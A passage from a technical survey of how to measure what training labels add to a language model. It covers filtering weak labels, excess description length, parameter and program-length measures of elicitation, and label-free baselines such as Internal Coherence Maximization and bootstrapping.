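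Somerstep and colleagues also analyse label refinement, in which the original student sees some weakly labeled examples in its prompt and writes new labels. This avoids copying the supervisor's biased answers, but the student may infer the wrong concept from the examples. If that happens 10% of the time, about 10% of the new labels come from the wrong concept, and producing more labels doesn't lower that proportion. They prove that another procedure could recover the correct answers from the same data, though they consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The weak labels therefore contain information that the usual training methods don't extract.

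### Learning which labels to trust

The errors that remain in a set of labels matter less if the student never trains on them, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues filter the labels. A small network uses the weak supervisor's internal activations at the last word of each answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates.

For world-knowledge questions, the researchers trained the filter on gold labels from MMLU, then applied it to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. They report recovery instead of PGR. Recovery is how much a student trained on weak labels improves over the untrained student, as a share of the improvement from the same number of gold labels. Across eight students, recovery ranged from 12% to 91% with unfiltered labels and from 93% to 114% with filtered ones. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student gained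 0.9 points from unfiltered labels and 7.1 from filtered ones.

Most of this improvement probably came from the filtered labels' higher accuracy. The supervisors answered about half of the questions correctly, whereas the filtered labels were 93% to 98% correct on average. The chess experiments are a better test of whether equally accurate labels can differ in value. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Qwen3 students solved after training on 50,000 labels.

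| Student | Weak labels, random puzzles | Weak labels, easier puzzles | Weak labels, filtered | Gold labels, same puzzles as filtered | Gold labels, random puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| 4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| 8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| 14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 39.9 |

The filter tends to choose easier puzzles, so the researchers also trained students on weak labels for random puzzles of the same difficulty. They say these labels were about as accurate as the unfiltered ones. These easier puzzles helped the two smaller students and hurt the two larger ones. Even when every label was gold, the filtered puzzles were better than random ones for the largest and smallest students, but slightly worse for the other two.

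Replacing the filtered weak labels with gold ones changed fewer than 5% of the labels and slightly lowered all four scores. The chess program Stockfish rated some of the supervisor's "wrong" moves above the official solutions. A label counted as an error can therefore be more useful than the gold label.

The students' high scores with unfiltered labels are harder to explain, because the supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. Much of the gain may come from the students learning the answer format.

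The effect of unfiltered labels also varied between experiments in mathematics. Labels from a Qwen3 model that scored 4.3% on competition problems raised a larger Qwen3 student's score from 18.9% to 26.0%, close to the 27.4% it reached with gold labels. In another test, unfiltered labels from Gemma 3 1B lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 45.8% to 43.0%, while filtered ones raised it to 51.1%. The experiments used different supervisors, problems and amounts of data as well as different students, so the type of student may not be what caused the results to differ.

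### The gold labels behind the filter

The filter for world-knowledge questions trained on roughly 100,000 gold labels from MMLU, while each student trained on at most 2,000 filtered labels per benchmark. Since MMLU is a separate dataset from the benchmarks, the method makes sense when similar questions already have answers. But no baseline trains the student directly on the MMLU labels, so it is unclear whether training a filter is the best use of them.

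A filter can learn from far fewer gold labels. On chess, a filter trained on 100 gold labels ranked a correct weak label above a wrong one 76% of the time. This rose to 84% with 1,000 labels and 96% with 50,000. On multiple-choice questions, a filter trained on chess ranked them correctly 56% of the time, little better than chance, so a new type of task needs its own gold labels.

Deciding how many weak labels to keep also requires gold labels. In the world-knowledge experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set this number by counting the supervisor's correct answers on the target questions, which requires a gold label for every question. They also tested a method that needs only a small labeled sample. On chess, they used 3,000 gold labels to find a cutoff that should leave at most 10% errors, and it kept 16% of the weak labels. The error rate stayed below 10%, but the guarantee holds only for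 a cutoff chosen in advance, and they had tried many. After they corrected for this, no cutoff met the target.

### Measuring the difference between two supervisors

Label accuracy doesn't measure how much a set of labels adds, because it counts errors the student copies the same as errors the student filters out. Researchers can compare two supervisors directly by training one copy of the student on each supervisor's labels and scoring both copies against gold labels.

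Comparing the two copies requires gold labels only for the questions they answer differently, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If one copy is right on 60 of those and the other on 40, their accuracy differs by 2 points across all 1,000. Two equally good copies would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so a firm conclusion would take more questions. The same method works for comparing either copy with the no-label baseline.

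## How many bits does a model absorb in fine-tuning?

Two student models can gain the same 30 points of accuracy from their labels even if one only had to identify the task and the other learned thousands of separate facts. The second model absorbed far more information from its labels. Codelength can measure this difference, which accuracy misses, because a label takes many bits to encode when the student gave it a low probability and few when the student gave it a high one.

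### Sending the labels one at a time

Donoway and colleagues explain the method with two people, Alice and Bob. They have identical copies of a pretrained model and have agreed on every detail of how to train it. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She wants Bob to have the same fine-tuned model she does. Sending the weights could take billions of bits, so she sends him the labels instead.

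1. Both copies of the model predict the first label.
2. Alice sends the label in a code built from that prediction. The cost is the label's codelength.
3. Alice and Bob each train their copy on the label, which keeps the copies identical.
4. They repeat these steps for the next label, until Bob has them all.

A label takes 1 bit to send if the model gives it a probability of 0.5. If the model has improved by the hundredth label and gives it a probability of 0.95, that label takes 0.07 bits. The total for all the labels is the prequential ("predictive sequential") codelength. Once Bob has every label, he can train for as many further passes as Alice did without her sending anything more.

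The total is the sum of the training losses from the first pass through the data, converted to bits, so it can be calculated without carrying out this exchange. Training software usually records those losses. When a model trains in batches, each label's loss is based on the probability the model gave it before updating on that batch.

### Excess description length

Part of the total is unavoidable. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect student will find some of them surprising. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the final model would still need for the same number of new labels. The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

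EDL = (ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓn) − n × L

Here ℓi is the codelength of the i-th training label just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average codelength on new labels from the same source.

Suppose five labels take 1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 bits to encode, for a total of 3.0. The final model encodes each new label in 0.4 bits, or five in 2.0 bits. EDL is the difference, 1.0 bit. Adding up each label's excess over 0.4 bits gives the same answer (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0).

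Further passes over the same five labels might lower the test loss to 0.3. EDL would then rise to 1.5 bits, because the model would have learned more from the same message.

EDL differs from the marginal contribution of the labels. If a typical new label took 1.0 bit with the untrained model, the marginal contribution is the 0.6 bits that training saves on every new label. EDL is counted only once, and is the 1.0 bit of extra surprise during training.

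The idea has several predecessors. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) used sequential coding to compress a dataset and a neural network together. Blier and Ollivier argued that the total codelength "contained" a description of the network, according to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) used codelengths to measure how easy it is to extract a property from a model's internal representations.

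EDL's closest predecessor is surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2021. It subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach. That loss is rarely known, so Donoway and colleagues replaced it with the trained model's loss, which researchers can measure. If the lowest possible loss in the example is 0.3, surplus description length is 1.5 bits and EDL is 1.0 bits.

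*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits the total nearly the same way and treats the excess as the description length of the final model. Retraining a model from scratch for every new label would take a great deal of compute, so the paper adds labels in blocks.

### Properties of EDL

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average if no training step is expected to increase the model's loss on new examples. Every earlier version of the model then predicts no better than the final one, so each label's excess is zero or more on average. The condition can fail if the learning rate is too high or if training continues after the model starts memorising its labels. A negative average means training made the model worse at predicting new labels.

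EDL from a single run can also be slightly negative by chance. The standard deviation of EDL grows roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so small datasets give noisy estimates of EDL per label. Repeating the run with the examples in different orders shows how large this noise is.

If the labels are random, nothing in them helps to predict new ones, so EDL should be close to zero. The proof of this assumes that the model starts by giving every label equal probability, which a pretrained student may not do. If the student gives its top answer a probability of 0.9, random yes-or-no labels take 1.74 bits each to encode on average at first, and 1 bit each once it has learned to predict 50–50. EDL is then positive, although the student has learned only that its answers don't predict these labels. If it memorises the labels instead and becomes overconfident on new inputs, EDL can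 be negative.

EDL also depends on the training method. With a lower learning rate, the losses on the five labels might be 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 bits, and extra passes might then bring the test loss down to the same 0.4. EDL would then be 2.0 bits instead of 1.0. If all five labels were in one batch, each with a loss of 1.0 bit before training, EDL would be 3.0 bits for the same final test loss.

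Donoway and colleagues call this dependence "not a defect but a feature", since models learn more efficiently with some training methods than with others. But it makes EDL a poor measure of the information in a dataset. Comparing two datasets or two students requires the same training method for both, and a model that learns slowly will appear to have absorbed more than one that learns quickly.

Learning the answer format can distort the measurement further. Suppose a task has four answer options and, before fine-tuning, the model gives a probability of only 1/256 to replying with a single letter. Encoding the first label then takes 8 bits for the format and 2 for the choice of letter. Those 8 bits could exceed everything the model later learns about the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or establishing the format beforehand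 with instructions or examples.

### Elicitation and teaching

The relation between EDL and the total improvement is

L0 − L = (L0 − A) + EDL / n

where L0 is the test loss before training, L is the test loss at the end, and A is the average test loss of the successive models during the first pass. All of these are expected values. Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as an upper bound on the improvement. But L0 − A is never negative under their own condition, so EDL per label is a lower bound, and the improvement can be much larger.

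This gap makes EDL useful. Suppose each of a student's first two labels takes 1 bit to encode and each later one takes 0.1 bits. After 1,000 labels, EDL is only 1.8 bits, but every new label takes 0.9 fewer bits than the first two did. A large improvement from so few bits suggests elicitation, in which fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had.

Donoway and colleagues also predict that, as the dataset grows, EDL per label will fall steadily in elicitation but rise at first in teaching.

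They explain the rise with a student that has to learn K separate facts, each from a single example. An example about an unfamiliar fact costs Δ bits more than one about a familiar fact. If the examples cover the facts at random, the expected EDL after n labels is approximately

EDL = Δ × [K − (K + n) e^(−n/K)]

The table gives the results for 100 facts with Δ = 1 bit.

| Number of labels | EDL (bits) | EDL per label |
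|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 96 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

The first ten labels are hard for the student to predict, but training on them barely helps with new questions, because most of those are about other facts. EDL per label peaks when the labels have covered about 83% of the facts, then falls because most further labels repeat facts the student has already learned.

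However, pure selection can produce the same shape. Suppose an ideal learner has to pick one of 1,024 equally likely concepts using correct yes-or-no labels. After five labels, about 33 concepts still fit, so the next label is almost as uncertain as the first, and EDL is only about 0.1 bits. After 20 labels, the learner has almost certainly found the concept, and EDL is about 10 bits, as it still is after 100 labels. EDL per label therefore rises from 0.02 to 0.5 bits and then falls to 0.1. If the labels contained random errors, the learner would need more labels and the rise would last longer.

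A rising curve is therefore weak evidence of teaching, especially when the labels are weak. The total is more informative because it can't exceed 10 bits for this learner, whereas in the other example it grows with the number of facts.

*Bits That Count*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports different EDL patterns for elicitation and teaching across several model families and sizes. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When the model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach much of its best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

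*Bits That Count* reports controlled experiments showing that the patterns depend on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues describe one test in which researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator. A task that had previously shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern. Such experiments are the strongest evidence for the distinction, much better than the shape of a curve alone, because the researchers controlled what the model had learned.

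The experiments that Donoway and colleagues preview used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and the 1-billion-parameter TinyStories model. They also tested how EDL predicts when low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, will fall short. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. It did worse than full fine-tuning once EDL per trained parameter passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. Teaching the related skill first lowered the threshold by a factor of 10 to 100.

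It's unclear why an adapter reaches its limit at a hundredth of the bits when the model already has the ability. Part of the reason may be that there is little to absorb in elicitation. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is still an open question.

### How much information is in the weights?

Donoway and colleagues interpret EDL as information absorbed into the model's weights. But every bit that Alice sends describes a label, not a weight. Yang and colleagues prove a connection between codelengths and weights for a close relative of EDL, the prequential regret. It subtracts the final model's codelength on the training labels instead of on new ones:

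regret = EDL + n × (test loss − training loss)

In the five-label example, suppose the final model needs only 0.1 bits for each training label. The regret is 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 bits. EDL accounts for 1.0 of these bits, and the other 1.5 reflect how much better the model fits its training labels than new ones.

Yang and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the training labels and the final weights, given the inputs, is at most the average regret. The weights therefore cannot contain more bits about the labels than the average regret. If training is deterministic, the average regret also limits the average number of bits needed to specify the weights, using a code suited to the weights that the method tends to produce on those inputs. This gives a precise meaning to Blier and Ollivier's claim that the codelength contains a description of the network.

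The theorem assumes that the final model gives its training labels at least as much probability as someone could give them by looking only at the weights. This assumption can fail if the model fits its labels poorly or memorises them so thoroughly that the weights almost identify them. Yang and colleagues can't check this directly for a real network. The theorem also doesn't apply to EDL itself. When the training loss is lower than the test loss, EDL is smaller than the regret, and the weights may contain more bits about the labels than EDL measures.

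The regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance in tests on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labeled photographs. Some of this correlation is built in, because the regret includes n times the gap in loss. The networks were image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

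Yang and colleagues also use the theorem to derive a limit on test errors, but for deterministic training the limit is trivial. The calculation includes the bits needed to specify which examples were used for training. Those bits alone make the limit so loose that it allows every test label to be wrong, even when the regret is zero.

### Applying EDL to weak labels

Donoway and colleagues don't analyse weak labels, so the following is inferred from their definition. The main question is which labels to use for the test loss. The definition requires new labels from the same source as the training labels, which here is the weak supervisor, but the aim of training is to predict gold labels.

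Two supervisors could both be 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions, one because it makes random errors and the other because it exactly follows a rule that is wrong 20% of the time. A student trains on 1,000 labels from one of them. It predicts 50–50 for the first 100 labels, then suddenly learns the pattern. After that, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 if the supervisor's errors are random, and gives the supervisor's answer a probability of 0.99 if the supervisor follows the rule.

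| | Random errors | Errors that follow a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy on gold labels | 100% | 80% |
| EDL, test loss on new weak labels | 28 bits | 99 bits |
| EDL formula, test loss on gold labels | 428 bits | −1,227 bits |

EDL on new weak labels is more than three times as high for the student that learned the wrong rule. Labels that follow a rule are more predictable, so the student absorbs more information from them. Some of that information is about the supervisor's mistakes, and EDL doesn't distinguish it from useful information.

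Using gold labels only for the test loss is worse. The student that learned the rule is confidently wrong on a fifth of the gold labels, which raises its test loss so much that the result is strongly negative. Donoway and colleagues note that a large negative value can be a sign that a model has absorbed something from its training data that doesn't transfer to the test data, which fairly describes this student. But the 428 bits for the other student are misleading. The weak training labels contain random errors and the gold test labels don't, so the difference grows with every training label, even after the student has stopped learning.

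A more consistent method would score gold labels throughout. Before each update on a weak label, the researcher would record the codelength of the gold label for the same input, and would also use gold labels in the final subtraction. The two students would then get 68 bits and −34 bits. The second value is negative because that student's loss on gold labels rose from 1.0 to 1.34 bits, even though its accuracy improved from 50% to 80%. This method needs a gold label for every training input, and it no longer corresponds to a message that would let Bob reproduce the model.

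EDL can also be positive when a student learns only the supervisor's error rate. Suppose a student already knows the task and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 before training, and the weak labels have 20% random errors. Each label takes an average of 0.79 bits to encode at first. If the student learns to predict the labels as well as possible, it lowers its confidence to 0.8, and the average falls to 0.72 bits. If this change happens only after 100 labels, EDL is about 6 bits. But the student's accuracy hasn't changed, and its average codelength on gold labels has risen from 0.15 to 0.32 bits.

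EDL on weak labels therefore measures how much the student learned about its supervisor's labels. To find out how much the student learned about the task, researchers still need its performance on gold labels before and after training.

### How many parameters have to change?

Another approach measures how much the model has to change, regardless of how surprising the labels were. If training a few parameters produces almost the same improvement as training all of them, the model probably already had most of what the task requires.

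*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tested this by training only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters. It measured how far each run closed the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned copy. Unlike PGR, this measure uses the student's own performance before training as its baseline.

Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

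At 16 bits per parameter, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, and 10,000 can hold 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. These are upper limits on the information the model needed, because a better choice of parameters might achieve the same result with fewer, and training rarely uses all the bits available in a parameter.

Two recent studies measured how much information a trained parameter stores. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 facts about 13-digit numbers, some random and some real book identifiers. The adapters stored about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, though they may have been able to hold more.

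Both studies measured memorisation of specific items, whereas EDL measures only the information that helps with new examples. The amount stored also depends on the training method. In the first study, ordinary fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in a set of two-digit secrets, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, stored none. The parameter count therefore limits how much information a model can absorb, but the actual amount may be far lower.

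### How short a program can adapt the model?

Parameter counts can't be compared directly with prompts or training examples, which also adapt a model to a task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts all of these on one scale by measuring the length of a computer program. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly brings out that knowledge.

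They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using that model:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given weights θ

The program can use the model's weights and standard software libraries without counting their length. Everything else has to be in the program, including any examples, prompts or new weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program:

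- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt with a few examples, and sometimes an explanation of the task.
- **Training data.** The program contains compressed examples and trains the model on them. To save space, it uses the model to compress each batch just before training on it, as Alice does with her labels. Unlike Alice's message, it has to include the inputs.
- **Adapters.** The program contains the weights of a trained adapter.

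Prompts gave the best results for very short programs, training data for medium ones and adapters for long ones. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

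Most of the shortest program is Python code. A prompt program needs 3,704 bits of code, so if the 4,358-bit program was a prompt program, only 654 bits were left for the prompt. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

With random weights, Olmo3-7B got at most 1.1% of the math problems right, whichever program the researchers used. After pretraining, its best score was 67.6%, but that took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). Post-training then teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) improved scores little, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that less than a kilobyte can be enough for high performance.

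Post-training therefore made strong performance much easier to reach. It also raised the best score, which for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, went from 58.4% to 82.8% on the math problems. But the post-training data included the training sets for both main benchmarks in this comparison, math and instruction following, so the weights already contained some of the information that a program would otherwise have had to supply.

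### Why these lengths are only upper bounds

No general method can find the shortest program for every task, so researchers can report only the shortest one they have found. Its length is an upper bound on the minimum, since a shorter program may exist.

One result shows how loose such a bound can be. Pretrained SmolLM3's math performance kept improving until about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), roughly the size of the model, which has 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each. But the compressed math dataset takes only about 30 million bits. If the fully fine-tuned model learned from nothing else, a program containing the dataset could reproduce its weights by repeating the training, and would be more than a thousand times shorter than 50 billion bits.

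The measure also doesn't count the data needed to find the program. Suppose a researcher writes 1,024 prompts, tests each on the same 5,000 gold-labeled questions, and keeps the best. Identifying that prompt among the 1,024 takes 10 bits, but choosing it took 5,000 labels. Similarly, a run that trains only 100 parameters may need thousands of examples to find good values. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the final program, though they trained their math adapters on examples from a dataset of 395,000.

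If a few labels are enough to adapt a model, then a short program can adapt it, because the program can contain those labeled examples and the code to train on them. But a short program can exist even when a few labels aren't enough, because finding it may have taken many more.

Limiting program length or the number of trained parameters could also keep a student from memorising random errors in weak labels, though this too is an inference. A student that can change only 100 parameters has at most 1,600 bits, so it can't memorise 2,000 random errors among 10,000 labels, which would take about 7,200 bits. If the student already has the right concept, 1,600 bits may still be enough to select that concept. But the limit wouldn't protect the student from errors that follow a simple rule, because selecting that rule might take just as few bits.

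## How well does the model do with no labels or random ones?

Accuracy, codelength and program length can all measure how much a student has changed, but each needs a starting point. For labels, that is the no-label baseline, which is easy to set too low.

Researchers often measure the no-label baseline with zero-shot prompting, in which the prompt describes the task but gives no examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports zero-shot scores for pretrained Llama 3.1 models on three tasks. On GSM8K, the model judges whether a proposed solution to a school math problem is correct. On TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that people often get wrong. On Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. Zero-shot accuracy was close to guessing, at about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. Fine-tuning on labels raised it to 78.1%, 92.0%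 and 65.5%, respectively.

By these numbers, the labels added between 15 and 32 points. But a small flaw in the prompt can hide what a pretrained model knows. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, noticed that the prompts ended with a space. Llama models usually read a space as the start of the next word, so a separate space tends to come before a number. When given "The capital of France is" followed by an extra space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved accuracy a little in the zero-shot case and more when the prompt contained examples.

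### How a model can label its own training data

A better baseline trains the student without anyone supplying labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced one such method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The model labels the training inputs itself, and ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together.

The search scores each set of labels in two ways. The first, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. The search hides one label, puts all the other labeled examples in the prompt, and records the probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the log probabilities. If the labels all follow one concept the model has, each is easy to predict from the rest. For example, a model given "honesty is more harmless than lying" marked as true can predict the label for "writing correct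 code is more harmless than hacking the tests".

The second part counts contradictions. Two different answers to the same math problem can't both be correct, and two replies can't each be better than the other. Without this part, the search could give every example the same label, which would make the labels perfectly predictable and useless. The full score is

score = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

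The number of possible label sets is far too large to try them all, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Label eight examples at random.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical link to an example that already has a label. The search can also return to a labeled example and correct it.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
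5. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep the set anyway with probability e^(Δ/T). The temperature T starts at 10 and falls, so the search becomes stricter over time.

Step 4 matters because contradictions barely lower the score. With α at its usual starting value of 50, a contradiction lowers the score less than a drop in one label's probability from 0.94 to 0.90 does.

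Mutual predictability is closely related to codelength, since ICM favours labels that would take few bits to send to someone who had the pretrained model and all the other labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* generalises this, arguing that ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling all approximately maximise the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and that this is the same as minimising a description length. In effect, ICM looks for the labelling that is most probable under the pretrained prior.

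### What is left for the labels to add

The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The student was Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two tasks.

| Task | Zero-shot | ICM, no labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Gold or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |

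Gold labels added about 30 points over zero-shot prompting on each of the first two tasks, but 1.1 points over ICM. GPT-4o's labels added 15 to 27 points over zero-shot prompting, but gave worse results than ICM on all three tasks.

The Alpaca labels are in effect weak labels, because each records one person's opinion, while the test labels are the majority vote of four people. The Alpaca labels added 15.5 points to the zero-shot score, but the student did 2.5 points better with no human labels.

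On another task, the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five hired annotators were right about 60% of the time. With ICM's labels as examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B reached about 80%, the same as with gold labels. It did much worse with the annotators' labels for the training examples, which were only 53.8% accurate. However, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75% on this task, 10 points above the original figure, and about 78% with gold labels, so in their tests even gold labels added only about three points.

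Shrivastava and colleagues also found that bootstrapping, in which a model's answers become examples for its next round of answers, is enough on its own to nearly match ICM's performance. The model first answers some training questions zero-shot. Eight of those answers, half "true" and half "false", go into the prompt for a new set of questions, and up to 128 of the new answers go into the prompt for the test questions. Between rounds, a program resolves contradictions in favour of the answer the model is most confident in.

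Bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many gold labels. A fine-tuned version closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. Bootstrapping was also much faster than ICM. It labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours on four high-end GPUs to label 256. Most researchers with enough compute to fine-tune the student can now run a no-label baseline of this kind.

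### Where labels still make a difference

The ICM paper includes a task designed to make the method fail. In each pair of poems, only one mentioned the sun, and that one counted as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with mentioning the sun. The model can surely tell whether a poem mentions the sun, so it didn't fail for lack of ability. A few labels, or one more sentence in the prompt, would probably have been enough to identify the concept.

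Other cases look less like selection. The same researchers trained reward models from two versions of Claude on 5,000 pairs of replies. ICM did slightly better than high-quality human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the human labels did better on average for the stronger Claude Sonnet 4. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels was right 66% of the time.

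Gold labels add more when the training set is larger. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the GSM8K and Alpaca training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with gold labels rose by about another 10 points. The label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55%. ICM itself wasn't tested at this size. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new. If so, the finding that labels add only a point on these tasks holds for a few thousand labels but not for tens of thousands.

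Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, tried ICM on opinions, which have no single correct answer. Llama 3.1 70B predicted how people in a given country would answer survey questions. It was right 71.7% of the time with ICM's labels in the prompt and 71.2% with gold ones. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. But the examples did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and they made predictions for Brazil worse. With the small model OLMo-3-7B, ICM's examples did worse than zero-shot prompting on three of four datasets.

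Mahbub and colleagues also found that human labels for the questions where ICM's uncertainty was highest helped more than human labels for arbitrary questions. One would expect this if labels mainly help where the pretrained prior is weak.

### Supervision that remains without labels

Without labels, the model still gets some human help. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes the coherence step as unsupervised but the training pipeline around it as semi-supervised.

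With no labels or random ones, the model gets most of its help from the prompt. A prompt that asks which reply is "more helpful and harmless" names the concept, so it supplies most of the information that labels would otherwise have to provide. The poem task shows how well the model does when the prompt doesn't name the concept.

The rules about contradictions help too, but on TruthfulQA they reveal information about the gold labels. ICM's rule for this dataset is that two answers to the same question must get the same label if their gold labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same gold label, so a model that recognises one of them as wrong can label the other three correctly. The labels for six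 proposed answers could carry up to six bits of information, but the rule leaves the model only one bit to find. The TruthfulQA score is therefore probably too high, though perhaps not by much, since removing the rule made results only moderately worse.

Balanced data is another form of help. In the bootstrapping experiments, half of the examples in each prompt were "true" and half "false", and the training sets were also roughly balanced. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods on unbalanced data. Two of the methods got much worse at judging math solutions when every training solution was correct, though not when every one was incorrect. On a task of spotting malicious computer commands, where at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method ranked a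 safe example above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. With Llama 3.1 70B, a simple classifier trained on labeled comparisons of numbers, which have nothing to do with computer commands, did so 87% of the time. These datasets also differ from most benchmarks in other ways, such as containing features that compete with the truth.

Researchers may also use gold labels to choose settings. ICM needs no gold labels to adjust α, which it lowers when the search rejects too many labels. But the choice to start with eight random labels came from preliminary runs, and judging those runs presumably did require gold labels. Deciding when to stop can matter even more. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca with the original settings, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labeled 256 examples. Someone with gold labels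 could have stopped at the peak. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems. The ICM results are therefore less secure than they look, but bootstrapping gives a similar baseline without ICM.

Hidden supervision can be as little as one bit. Some label-free methods fit a probe, which finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. Canavan and colleagues follow earlier work in using gold labels to pick whichever of the two possible assignments scores better, which turns 30% accuracy into 70%. The same bit is missing in Castelli and Cover's model, and a few gold labels would supply it. Canavan and colleagues also chose which layer to probe by its score on GSM8K, and choosing among 32 layers uses at most five bits.

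This hidden supervision is tiny compared with 2,000 labels, but if the student already has the right concept, it may have supplied most of the few bits needed to select it. Comparing against a baseline like ICM therefore measures what labels add to a clear prompt and sensible rules, rather than to no supervision at all. This is the right comparison for most practical decisions, since anyone who can collect labels can also write a prompt.

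### Random labels

A different control keeps the examples but gives them random labels. It splits the benefit of labeled examples into two parts:

gold − zero-shot = (random − zero-shot) + (gold − random)

The first part comes from everything the examples show besides correct labels, such as the kind of input, the possible answers and the format. The second part comes from the labels being correct.

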